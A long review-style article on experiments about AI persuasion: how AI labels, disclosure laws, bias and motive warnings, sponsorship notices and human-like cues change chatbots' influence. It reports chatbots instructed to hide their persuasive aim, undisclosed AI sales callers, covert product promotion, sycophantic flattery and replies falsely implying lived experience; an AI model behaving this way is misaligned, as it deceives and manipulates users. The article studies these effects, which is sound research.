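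The experiment's main weakness is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label group because they doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180. They made no equivalent exclusion from the AI group. People who doubt what researchers tell them may also be harder to persuade, so excluding them could exaggerate the effect of the human label. The researchers found no difference between excluded and retained participants in initial belief, age or education, but these don't measure scepticism. If none of the 87 had changed their minds, the human label's lead would shrink from 5.9 points to about 1.7, which a study of this size could not distinguish from chance. That assumption is pessimistic, so the experiment is still evidence for a human advantage, but weaker evidence than the 5.9-point lead suggests.

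Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues, who used a similar method. Health matters more to people than the assassination of John F. Kennedy, so they may examine the source of health advice more closely. People may also have come to view chatbots less favorably by the time of the later study. Neither explanation has direct support yet, since no experiment has varied the topic and the date while keeping everything else the same.

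Another health experiment suggests that people believe a correction more when it is attributed to an institution than to a chatbot. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 Chinese adults a false claim about flu vaccination in pregnancy, followed by a correction. Belief in the corrected statement was 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale when the correction was attributed to China's National Health Commission than when it was attributed to the DeepSeek chatbot. Belief did not differ significantly between DeepSeek and an unspecified online source. Xu and colleagues did not measure participants' prior beliefs, so they could not tell how much the corrections changed them.

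### Why do the results differ?

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Lu and colleagues asked how open people felt to an opposing view, Teigen and colleagues asked how persuasive an argument would be to someone else, and Gallegos, Goel, Boissin and Ballot each compared people's own opinions before and after an attempt to persuade them. A label could change one of these outcomes without changing the others.

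In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) asked participants for their opinion on a legal dilemma, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole. Participants then read an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor" and gave their opinion again. Among 196 people in the first of two studies, the two advisors changed opinions by similar amounts. Yet people approved of the AI less, rating it 49.1 out of 100 compared with 59.0 for the human in a case about an insanity plea.

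In the second study, 211 people heard opposing arguments from a human and an AI. Again both advisors changed opinions about equally, but approval in the insanity case fell to 45.4 for the AI and rose to 68.7 for the human. People trusted the AI's competence only slightly less than the human's, but trusted its morals much less. In the first study, approval of an advisor was also unrelated to how much people's opinions had changed. A study that measured only approval would therefore have found aversion to AI, even though the label made little difference to how much opinions changed. Aydin and Malle suggest that people judge the advice and the advisor separately.

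The choice of human comparison also affects what a study can show. An AI might persuade as well as an expert because readers ignore labels, or because they give the AI as much credit as they give the expert. Boissin and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because their experiment included neither a layperson nor an unlabelled speaker. Goel included a layperson and found that the ChatGPT label was not significantly more persuasive, which counts against the idea that people treat ChatGPT as an expert. Results from the unlabelled group in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues also count against it.

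A real effect may exist even when a result isn't statistically significant. Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a statistical model without labels or tones. A Bayes factor measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. The simpler model here leaves out six terms at once, including every interaction of label, tone and type of belief, so the figure is evidence against all six together and doesn't measure how large an effect the label alone could have.

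In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) decided in advance how small an effect of an AI label on persuasion they would call negligible. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and showed some of them a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. Their test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

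The table gives the margins of error for the experiments that report them. The figures are in points on a 100-point scale, and a negative number means the AI label made the message less persuasive.

| Experiment | Compared with | Effect of AI label | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human policy expert | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 (95%) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 (95%) |
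| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label | 0.06 | −1.97 to 2.08 (90%) |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | −5.88 | −9.17 to −2.58 (95%) |

Compared with an expert label, the AI label could have changed a policy message's effect by anything from a reduction of about a quarter to an increase of less than a tenth. When Gallegos and colleagues kept only people who had believed their label, the estimate moved to −1.82, with an interval from −3.74 to 0.10. This suggests that the AI label made messages slightly less persuasive, and that any increase was probably very small. Among older participants, the AI label did about 3 points worse than the human one.

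Comparing labelled with unlabelled messages understates any effect of believing that an AI wrote the message, because 31% of the unlabelled readers already believed this. The label raised that share to around 95%, so the difference between the groups is only about two thirds of the belief's full effect. The belief could make a message up to about 3 points more or less persuasive. Both estimates assume that the label works only by changing who readers think wrote the message.

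None of these comparisons supports a large persuasive bonus for seeming to be a machine. The evidence favors the view that content accounts for nearly all of a message's persuasive effect when the alternative to an AI label is a credible human or no label. The case for that view is weaker when the alternative is a campaigner with an obvious motive. Lu and colleagues found that people are more open to an AI than to an advocacy group, but it would take an experiment with similar speakers and a firm measure of opinions to show whether that openness leads people to change their minds.

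### Disclosure rules

These findings bear on laws that require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI system. In the US, members of Congress introduced two AI labelling bills in 2023, but neither passed.

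One aim of such rules is to make readers more critical. The machine heuristic suggests that a label could make them less critical, since a reader who learns that the rent-control paragraph came from a chatbot may stop looking for a landlord's interest behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their label did not change opinions, make the chatbot seem noticeably more or less manipulative, or affect how warmly people felt toward it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot prone to flattery and agreement. Among 2,610 participants, a basic notice that the system was an AI had no significant effect on any measure of how people saw it.

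The chat experiment can't show whether believing that a speaker is a machine matters, because almost everyone believed it already. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The label therefore hardly changed the share of believers in the formula above, so even a strong effect of belief would have produced almost no gap between the groups. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr do show that a notice of this kind is unlikely to make an obvious chatbot less persuasive, though also telling people the chatbot's purpose and instructions did reduce its influence.

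Disclosure should matter more where people would otherwise assume they are dealing with a human. In the sales calls that Luo and colleagues studied, for example, customers had no other warning that the caller was a machine, and disclosure sharply cut purchases. Ballot and colleagues note that their result gives malicious actors a reason to hide that a message came from an AI, and Goel expects a similar temptation if public trust in AI falls. A duty to disclose would then work mainly by stopping people from trusting a chatbot because they think it is human. This benefit is separate from making readers sceptical of machines, and experiments that compare an AI label with no label will not measure it.

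Labels can also affect the messages around them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an "implied truth effect" in misinformation research, in which warnings on some items make items without warnings more credible, even after researchers explain the policy to participants. It also describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues using Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds contain such a mixture, but most persuasion experiments show each person one message or one chatbot. A labelling rule that had no effect on the labelled rent-control paragraph could still make readers trust an unlabelled one beside it more, even if a chatbot wrote it.

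## What happens when a chatbot no longer seems neutral?

Most people who use a chatbot know that it is a machine, but they may know much less about what it is designed to promote. In several recent experiments, researchers therefore used speakers openly identified as machines and varied whether people saw them as neutral. If a chatbot is more persuasive because people assume it is neutral, it should become less persuasive when they stop assuming that.

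People can come to believe that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still consider it impartial. For example, a patient can know that his doctor wants to talk him out of smoking and still think she is impartial about the evidence on tobacco.

### Warnings of political bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, challenged the belief that ChatGPT is neutral. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The model was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Participants knew they were talking with ChatGPT.

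Before the conversation, a control group saw a screen with no information, and the other participants read one of three messages. The "undirected" message said that no AI system can be perfectly neutral but that companies try to reduce bias. The light warning told Republicans that ChatGPT's training data favored left-leaning sources, and told Democrats that it favored right-leaning ones. The heavy warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and donated to Joe Biden's campaign, and saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

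Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the light warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The light warning therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the heavy warning by 28% (16% to 40%). In the control group, 34.4% of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the heavy warning. After the undirected message, agreement was only 0.03 points higher than in the control group (standard error 0.09).

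Goel found that people who considered AI objective were no more open to persuasion by ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison's evidence is stronger because they changed that belief in randomly chosen participants, while Goel only measured it.

However, their warnings not only removed the chatbot's neutrality but also placed it on the side of a party that the participant opposed. The heavy warning also linked it to a politician whom many participants probably disliked. Participants may have resisted because they saw the chatbot as an opponent, which is a stronger reaction than no longer seeing it as impartial. The undirected message cast doubt on the chatbot's neutrality without naming an opponent, and its lack of effect fits this explanation. But that message was mild, and it also said that the system was designed to give balanced answers, which may have offset any doubt it raised.

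Warning participants that the chatbot favours their *own* party would make it seem partisan without making it seem hostile. The result could still be hard to interpret, because people often find a speaker more credible when he argues against his own side. A Republican might take a correction about tax cuts more seriously from a chatbot she thought was Republican.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also expected that some people might use the warning as a shortcut and stop engaging. To test this, they had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and choose the one in which the human was more argumentative, or more dismissive. People who had read the heavy warning wrote more and argued back more than the control group, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot. So presumed neutrality may help a chatbot persuade partly by discouraging objections. A reader who trusts the rent-control paragraph,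 for example, might not ask about exemptions for new buildings, which a suspicious reader might raise at once.

### Announcing the aim and removing the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. To find out why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, they ran a series of ablations, each changing or removing one ingredient of the conversation. In the first of two studies, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4 for three rounds and rated their confidence again.

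| Version of the conversation | Fall in confidence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| AI instructed to be brief | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
| AI forbidden to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

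Announcing the AI's aim changed little. After adjusting for how strongly people believed the theory at the start, Costello and colleagues estimated that the announcement reduced the effect by 1.79 points. The 95% credible interval ran from a loss of 6.11 points to a gain of 2.48. (A credible interval is the range in which the true value probably lies, given the data and the assumptions of the model.)

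Forbidding the AI from using facts mattered much more. Without them, it lowered people's confidence in their theory by 3.8 points, and that drop may not all be due to persuasion. In the second study, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, people who talked with the AI about an unrelated topic also became 1.4 points less confident. If the same drop occurred in the first study, persuasion accounts for only about 2.4 of the 3.8 points.

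This is a serious problem for the view that people defer to machines. Participants in the version without facts got the same introduction to the AI as everyone else, and the AI still told them it thought the theory was false. If people simply accept the verdict of an apparently neutral machine, that should have been enough to persuade them. But the AI also filled the conversation with analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. Those appeals may have put some people off, so this version doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict alone.

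Costello and colleagues also analysed what the AI wrote and found that participants' confidence fell more when its messages contained more evidence and reasoned rebuttal, and when they cited more sources and experts. Building rapport and telling stories weren't linked to larger falls. Persuaded participants mostly credited the facts, although people often don't notice when they rely on a rule of thumb. Some unpersuaded participants complained that the AI was not objective or trustworthy.

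The AI's effect was somewhat larger among people who generally trusted AI more. Costello and colleagues combined their second study with two earlier experiments, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in "new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Each additional point of trust was associated with a further 2.13-point fall in confidence. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI reduced confidence by 14.1 points among people with average trust and by 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above average, and it still reduced confidence by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average.

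The less trusting group therefore changed about a quarter less than people with average trust, which is close to the loss DiGiuseppe and Robison found. But the two figures measure different things. Nobody assigned trust at random, and someone can generally trust new technology while thinking a chatbot has a political side. The second study alone gave evidence against any link with trust, although its result did not differ significantly from those of the two earlier experiments.

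### Do the two results conflict?

Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI did not need to seem neutral to have a large effect. This is compatible with a loss of the size that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. If a warning removed 28% of a 10.9-point effect, the loss would be about 3 points:

> 0.28 × 10.9 ≈ 3.1

This is well within the interval for the announcement, which extends to a loss of 6.11 points. The range from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 16% to 40%, would be a loss of 1.7 to 4.4 points, all of which falls within that interval. The best estimate for the announcement is a loss of about 16%, the low end of the experiment's range.

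The study was also too small to detect a loss of 3 points reliably. Costello and colleagues report that each of their null comparisons had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 53% to 63% of the standard effect. Given the margin of error for the announcement, a true loss of 3 points would have reached statistical significance only about a third of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that announcing the aim does not destroy the AI's influence, but it doesn't show whether the AI loses a quarter of that influence or none.

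This comparison assumes that a warning removes the same share of any effect, whether the belief is about trade deficits or the moon landing. No experiment has tested that assumption.

The studies also removed different parts of the chatbot's presumed neutrality. Costello and colleagues describe their announcement as removing the AI's apparent neutrality, but the same instructions reminded participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". Participants were therefore told that it would try to persuade them but had no side, so they could have seen it as a patient sees a doctor. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead gave the chatbot a side without announcing that it would try to change anyone's mind.

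Neither experiment can show whether it matters that the speaker is a machine, because every version of the conspiracy conversation introduced the speaker as an "advanced AI" and everyone in the economics experiment knew the speaker was ChatGPT.

A chatbot's evidence can have a larger effect when the chatbot seems neutral, so its influence can't be divided into fixed shares for evidence and neutrality. A suspicious reader may search for flaws in evidence that a trusting reader accepts. Without evidence, that trust has little to strengthen. This would explain why removing facts eliminates most of a chatbot's influence and why a warning of bias can still reduce it by a quarter.

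### Warnings about motives

Other experiments avoid partisan hostility by warning people about AI's motives without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of a few sentences. It said that language models make honest mistakes but can also have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

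In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which generally argued against their initial position. On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the change in their views by 1.81 points (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Some read the same general warning, and others read a more specific one that also revealed which answer the AI was instructed to argue for.

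The general warning reduced the change by 3.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), and the specific warning reduced it by 3.50 (*p* = 0.046). The two did not differ significantly. People may have needed only a reason to look for one-sidedness, since the AI's position becomes obvious once it starts to argue. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the specific warning could still be moderately more effective.

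Across both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%), but the estimate depends on how they combined the results. When they pooled points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), only about a quarter of the average change of 8.42 points in the control groups. The two methods give different weight to topics on which the chatbot changed views a lot. The warnings clearly worked, but the 48.1% figure is less certain than its interval suggests.

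Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a similarly large loss of persuasive effect when they told people what a particular chatbot had been instructed to do. One group saw only an AI label, while another saw a card stating that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The card named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in the group that saw the card and by 13.1 points in the group that saw only the label, an adjusted difference of 6.83 points (4.40 to 9.26).

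People who saw the full disclosure found the conversation more manipulative, argued against the chatbot more in their heads and felt colder toward it. They were not significantly angrier, and anger was very low in every group. Initial opposition to the policy did not significantly change the effect of the disclosure. A chatbot can therefore lose much of its influence without people seeing it as a political enemy. This strengthens the case that partisan hostility does not fully explain DiGiuseppe and Robison's result.

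Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who saw no card had some reason to doubt that the chatbot was neutral. The card disclosed both exactly what the chatbot was trying to do and that it was supposed to conceal this. Learning about the concealment may have reduced trust more than learning about the aim.

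Orchinik and Rand's general warning reduced persuasion, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected message did not, although both were about language models in general and neither named a party. The undirected message described imperfect systems whose makers were trying to correct them, while the warning said that a model could have motives. People may excuse an adviser who makes mistakes more easily than one who wants something from them. If so, the most important part of presumed neutrality is the belief that the machine wants nothing. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments also differed in topic and wording.

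These larger losses are harder to reconcile with the conspiracy study, in which Costello and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that the AI kept at least half of its effect after they announced its aim. The prominence of the warnings may partly explain the difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made people look at the card for at least ten seconds and repeated the warning in banners throughout the chat, whereas Costello and colleagues added one sentence to a paragraph that also called the AI neutral.

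The type of belief may matter too, as Orchinik and Rand acknowledge. Their political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, so someone who expects a one-sided case has good reason to be wary of it. The AI's impartiality matters less when it offers a specific fact. In one of the conspiracy conversations, the AI explained that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag. A person who doubts the moon landing because the flag seemed to wave can check this, and it answers the doubt whether or not the AI is impartial.

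### Sponsored recommendations

A warning about a commercial motive had less effect on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers each choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. When they instructed the chatbot to promote these books, people chose one 61.2% of the time. When they also told people that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored", the rate was 55.5%, which was not significantly lower.

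People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Above that baseline, the chatbot's influence fell from about 41 percentage points to 36, a loss of 14%. Given the margins of error, the loss could be as large as about 30%.

A motive may matter less here because people could judge the books by their descriptions. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and a disappointing choice did little harm. Many people also failed to connect the labels with the chatbot's behaviour. Salvi and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. They scored accuracy as the share of named products that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. Accuracy averaged only 35.1% among people who had seen the warning and the labels.

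### How much influence does a chatbot lose?

The table compares the share of the chatbot's effect that each message removed. A negative figure means that the chatbot became more persuasive.

| Experiment | What people learned | Share of effect lost | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No AI system is perfectly neutral | 2% | −12% to 17% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Training data favours the other party | 23% | 9% to 35% |
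| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, with details about Altman | 28% | 16% to 40% |
| Costello and colleagues | The AI will try to persuade you | 16% | −25% to 51% |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some products | 14% | −3% to 30% |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives to persuade | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This chatbot's aim and instructions | 52% | 34% to 71% |

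The figures for the undirected message, Salvi and colleagues, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr are the reported differences divided by the effect without the message. The ranges for these figures leave out uncertainty about that effect, so they are slightly too narrow.

None of the messages eliminated the chatbot's influence, and even the most effective left about half of it. This supports the view that much of the influence comes from content. But not all of the remaining influence can be credited to content, because some people still see the chatbot as neutral after a warning. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, only 76% to 80% of people later remembered correctly whether they had read about a bias, and which one. Some of those who did remember may not have believed what they read. The table may therefore understate how much presumed neutrality contributes.

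Researchers may overestimate the value of seeming neutral if they test it by telling people that a chatbot can manipulate them, because that message makes the chatbot seem worse than a speaker with an ordinary point of view. They would need to compare the chatbot with a speaker that people consider honest but partial, such as an economist who openly favours the free market.

### Do warnings weaken accurate messages too?

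A warning is most useful if it makes people more resistant to misleading messages than to accurate ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning does this, and they leave its effect on beneficial persuasion to future research. The warning had no significant effect on general trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −2.35 to 0.69). They take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted at political persuasion. But someone could still trust AI for recipes and travel advice while rejecting an accurate answer about crime or immigration.

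DiGiuseppe and Robison provide more direct evidence, because they instructed their chatbot to be truthful and to argue for the economists' consensus. Their warnings made the chatbot's corrections about a quarter less effective. People who had read the heavy warning were also less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again, and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general. A warning can therefore make people less likely to accept accurate messages, at least when it makes the chatbot look like a political opponent. The conspiracy study is more encouraging, because the AI still corrected false beliefs after the researchers announced its aim, but the interval around that result is wide enough to include a loss of half the effect.

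No experiment here gave the same warning before both accurate and misleading messages, so none can show whether warnings make people more discerning or just harder to persuade. The general warning gives people little help in telling the two kinds of message apart, because it would cast as much doubt on the rent-control paragraph's sound point about incentives to build as on its omission of exemptions for new buildings. Disclosing the chatbot's position could help more, because a reader who knows that the chatbot has instructions to oppose rent control knows what it might leave out.

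People also hear accusations of AI bias outside experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and that prominent Democrats have warned about racial and gender bias in its data. In their control group, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. A politician could make a chatbot's accurate corrections less persuasive to supporters without rebutting them, by convincing supporters, fairly or not, that the chatbot is on the other side.

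## What do human-like cues add to a machine's influence?

A chatbot may gain influence by seeming like a machine, but companies also make chatbots seem like people. Most chatbots write "I", some have names, and many can speak aloud. These features are called anthropomorphic cues because they lead people to attribute human traits to a machine. A reader may trust a chatbot's paragraph on rent control because nobody with a stake seems to have written it. If the chatbot calls itself Alex and says it worries about tenants, the reader may like it more but see it as less impartial.

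### Cues in text and speech

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) divides the human-like cues in a chatbot's text into four groups: claims to be a person (including the use of "I"), claims to have a body, expressions of feelings or other inner states, and attempts to build a relationship, such as showing empathy.

A single reply can contain all four. In one of their examples, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot copes, and it replies that it has "found it helpful to take some deep breaths". The advice may be good, but the reply falsely implies that the chatbot has tried it.

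Other cues lie outside the message. A synthetic voice suggests a gender and an age, and a job title such as "adviser" suggests expertise. Dolan (2026), in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted*, reports research in which people were more willing to trust an AI financial adviser if it had a human-like name.

The cues also accumulate during a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model play the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. For nine of the 14 human-like behaviours they tracked, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. A reply that contained a cue also made cues more likely in the next reply. Experiments that show people a single message may therefore miss much of what makes a chatbot seem human.

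### Social habit or belief in a mind?

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people respond to computers socially out of habit. Over a lifetime with other people, they learn to return politeness and enjoy praise, and they apply the same rules to computers without thinking. For example, someone might soften a criticism to be polite when a computer asks for feedback on its own performance. If Nass and Reeves are right, a voice or the word "I" can affect even people who would say the computer isn't a person.

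Another account is that people actually attribute a mind to the machine. They conclude from its behaviour that it understands them or means well, and trust it for that reason. If this is right, the cues should work best on people who think the machine has a mind, and should lose much of their effect once they become convinced it doesn't. If the effect comes from habit instead, it should be harder to remove by argument.

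In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes, knowing that it was a chatbot. On a rating scale, 75% leaned towards calling it conscious. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They talked about how well the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). Participants may have thought of consciousness because it was on the scale.

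These answers fit the habit account better. So does an observation in Macrine (2026), *The Embodied Hijack*, that people keep describing AI systems as wanting and understanding things even when they know the systems have no inner life. But neither the answers nor the observation tests the account directly. A direct test would change what people believe about the machine's mind, keep the cues the same, and check whether the cues still worked.

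### What developers can change

Human speakers use all these cues too, and some do so deliberately, as when a politician puts on a "plain folks" act. A chatbot that writes in slang and emojis may have a similar effect. But a politician can only partly disguise their voice, age and past, while a developer can give the same chatbot a different name and voice for every customer, or remove both.

Language models learn human-like cues from text that people wrote, so nobody has to program each one. Developers then strengthen some of these habits and suppress others. The four chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had similar profiles, with a lot of relationship-building and frequent use of "I". The researchers suggest that developers are training their models to be friendlier and to talk less about having a family or a childhood.

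Design fashions also change. Apple advised developers working with Siri, its voice assistant, to avoid personal pronouns, but newer chatbots use "I" freely. According to an article published by the University of Sydney, OpenAI now lets people choose a "personality" for ChatGPT.

Ibrahim and colleagues also showed that developers can make a model seem more human through instructions alone. They instructed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to produce either many anthropomorphic behaviours or few, then had 1,101 people talk with it for 10 to 20 minutes. People rated the version with many such behaviours 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the version with few 3.25.

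This control makes a warm manner weaker evidence of real concern. A person who asks careful questions about someone's housing problem is spending time on it, which is some evidence that they care. A chatbot can ask the same questions because of a line in its instructions, and the company can have it ask a million people at almost no cost.

Peter, Riemer and West (2025) claim in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* that recent language models often write more persuasively and with more apparent empathy than people do, despite having no true empathy. This claim is mostly about what the models can do, so it does not show that seeming human makes them more persuasive.

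### Do the cues make people trust an answer?

A good test of a human-like cue keeps the information the same. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions to what looked like a language model, on subjects such as the usual dose of an antibiotic and the risks of entering a cave. Everyone got the same answers, except that they began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants also heard a synthetic female voice read the text aloud.

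People who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were generally no less likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. The voice may have raised the accuracy ratings for a reason unrelated to seeming human, because people may follow an answer better when they both hear and read it.

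Using "I" had no overall effect on any of these ratings, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, and answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert when the answers contained detailed medical information, but a personal opinion in answers about careers. If so, a human-like cue can make a machine seem less objective, at least on questions that call for judgement. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they did not ask participants whether the answers seemed subjective.

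Two years later, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reported the same pattern for 1,530 American adults. The voice again raised human-likeness and perceived accuracy, and "I" had no consistent effect. People aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older generations did, but the effects of the cues did not differ between generations. Because the study used the same design, it does not show whether the findings hold for open-ended conversations.

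In the 2024 study, people who found the system more human-like also trusted it more. But the voice made the system seem more human-like without raising overall trust, so the correlation doesn't establish that human-likeness produces trust. It may partly reflect how much people liked the system in general. The measure of human-likeness also included a question about competence, which is close to a question about trust.

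Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) separated human-likeness from trust more clearly in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They instructed Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of different traits. Fifty-eight people talked with versions that varied in warmth and competence, and another 57 talked with versions that varied in cognitive empathy (understanding the user's state of mind) and affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings). The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale rose when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

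| Trait | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | Not significant | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | Not significant |

The competent versions gained a lot of trust without seeming any more human, while the versions that seemed to share people's feelings came across as more human but were not trusted more. Warmth did raise trust, but nearly all of the gain came between minimal and medium warmth, so a chatbot may only need to avoid being cold.

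Competence may not matter four times as much as warmth in ordinary use. A chatbot instructed to be minimally competent is worse than anything a company would sell, so the experiment covered a wider range of competence than people normally encounter. Most participants were also young (average age about 21), and each saw nine versions, which probably made the differences more noticeable.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version of their chatbot had a local name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, and used an informal tone. It also showed warmth and asked social follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points more human-like than the least on a five-point scale, but did not rate it significantly more intelligent,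 competent or conscious.

The human-like version raised trust only in some groups, and a design that raised it in one country could lower it in another. The researchers measured trust by asking people about it and by having them play a standard trust game with real stakes, in which players decide how much to entrust to a partner who may not return it. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so some of the national differences may be due to chance. Still, the study is good evidence that human-like design doesn't reliably make people trust a chatbot.

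### Liking a chatbot and believing it

Trust ratings don't measure whether people changed their minds. Boissin and colleagues varied the tone of a chatbot that argued against people's false beliefs and found that a human-like tone didn't significantly affect how much those beliefs weakened.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and impressions in spoken conversations. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers assigned the model one of the two positions or none, but never told it to persuade.

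Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for the opposite. They also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when the model had no assigned position. These results show that a talking chatbot can change opinions, but not that the voice helped, because nobody had the same conversation in text.

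Frantzi and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, which they defined as reinforcing the user's opinion and avoiding any real challenge to it. This overlaps with the relationship-building that Ibrahim and colleagues counted. People in sycophantic conversations felt better about the experience, thought the model agreed with them more and found it more persuasive. But sycophancy was not significantly associated with how much their opinions changed.

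A chatbot's manner may therefore make people *feel* persuaded without persuading them. But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. About nine in ten conversations were sycophantic, which left few others for comparison. Given the margin of error, sycophantic conversations could have differed from the rest by about half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole effect of arguing that feminism had gone too far. The estimate also combines conversations that pushed people in opposite directions, so if sycophancy strengthened persuasion on both sides, the effects could have partly cancelled out. Finally, the researchers observed sycophancy as it occurred rather than assigning it to some conversations and not others.

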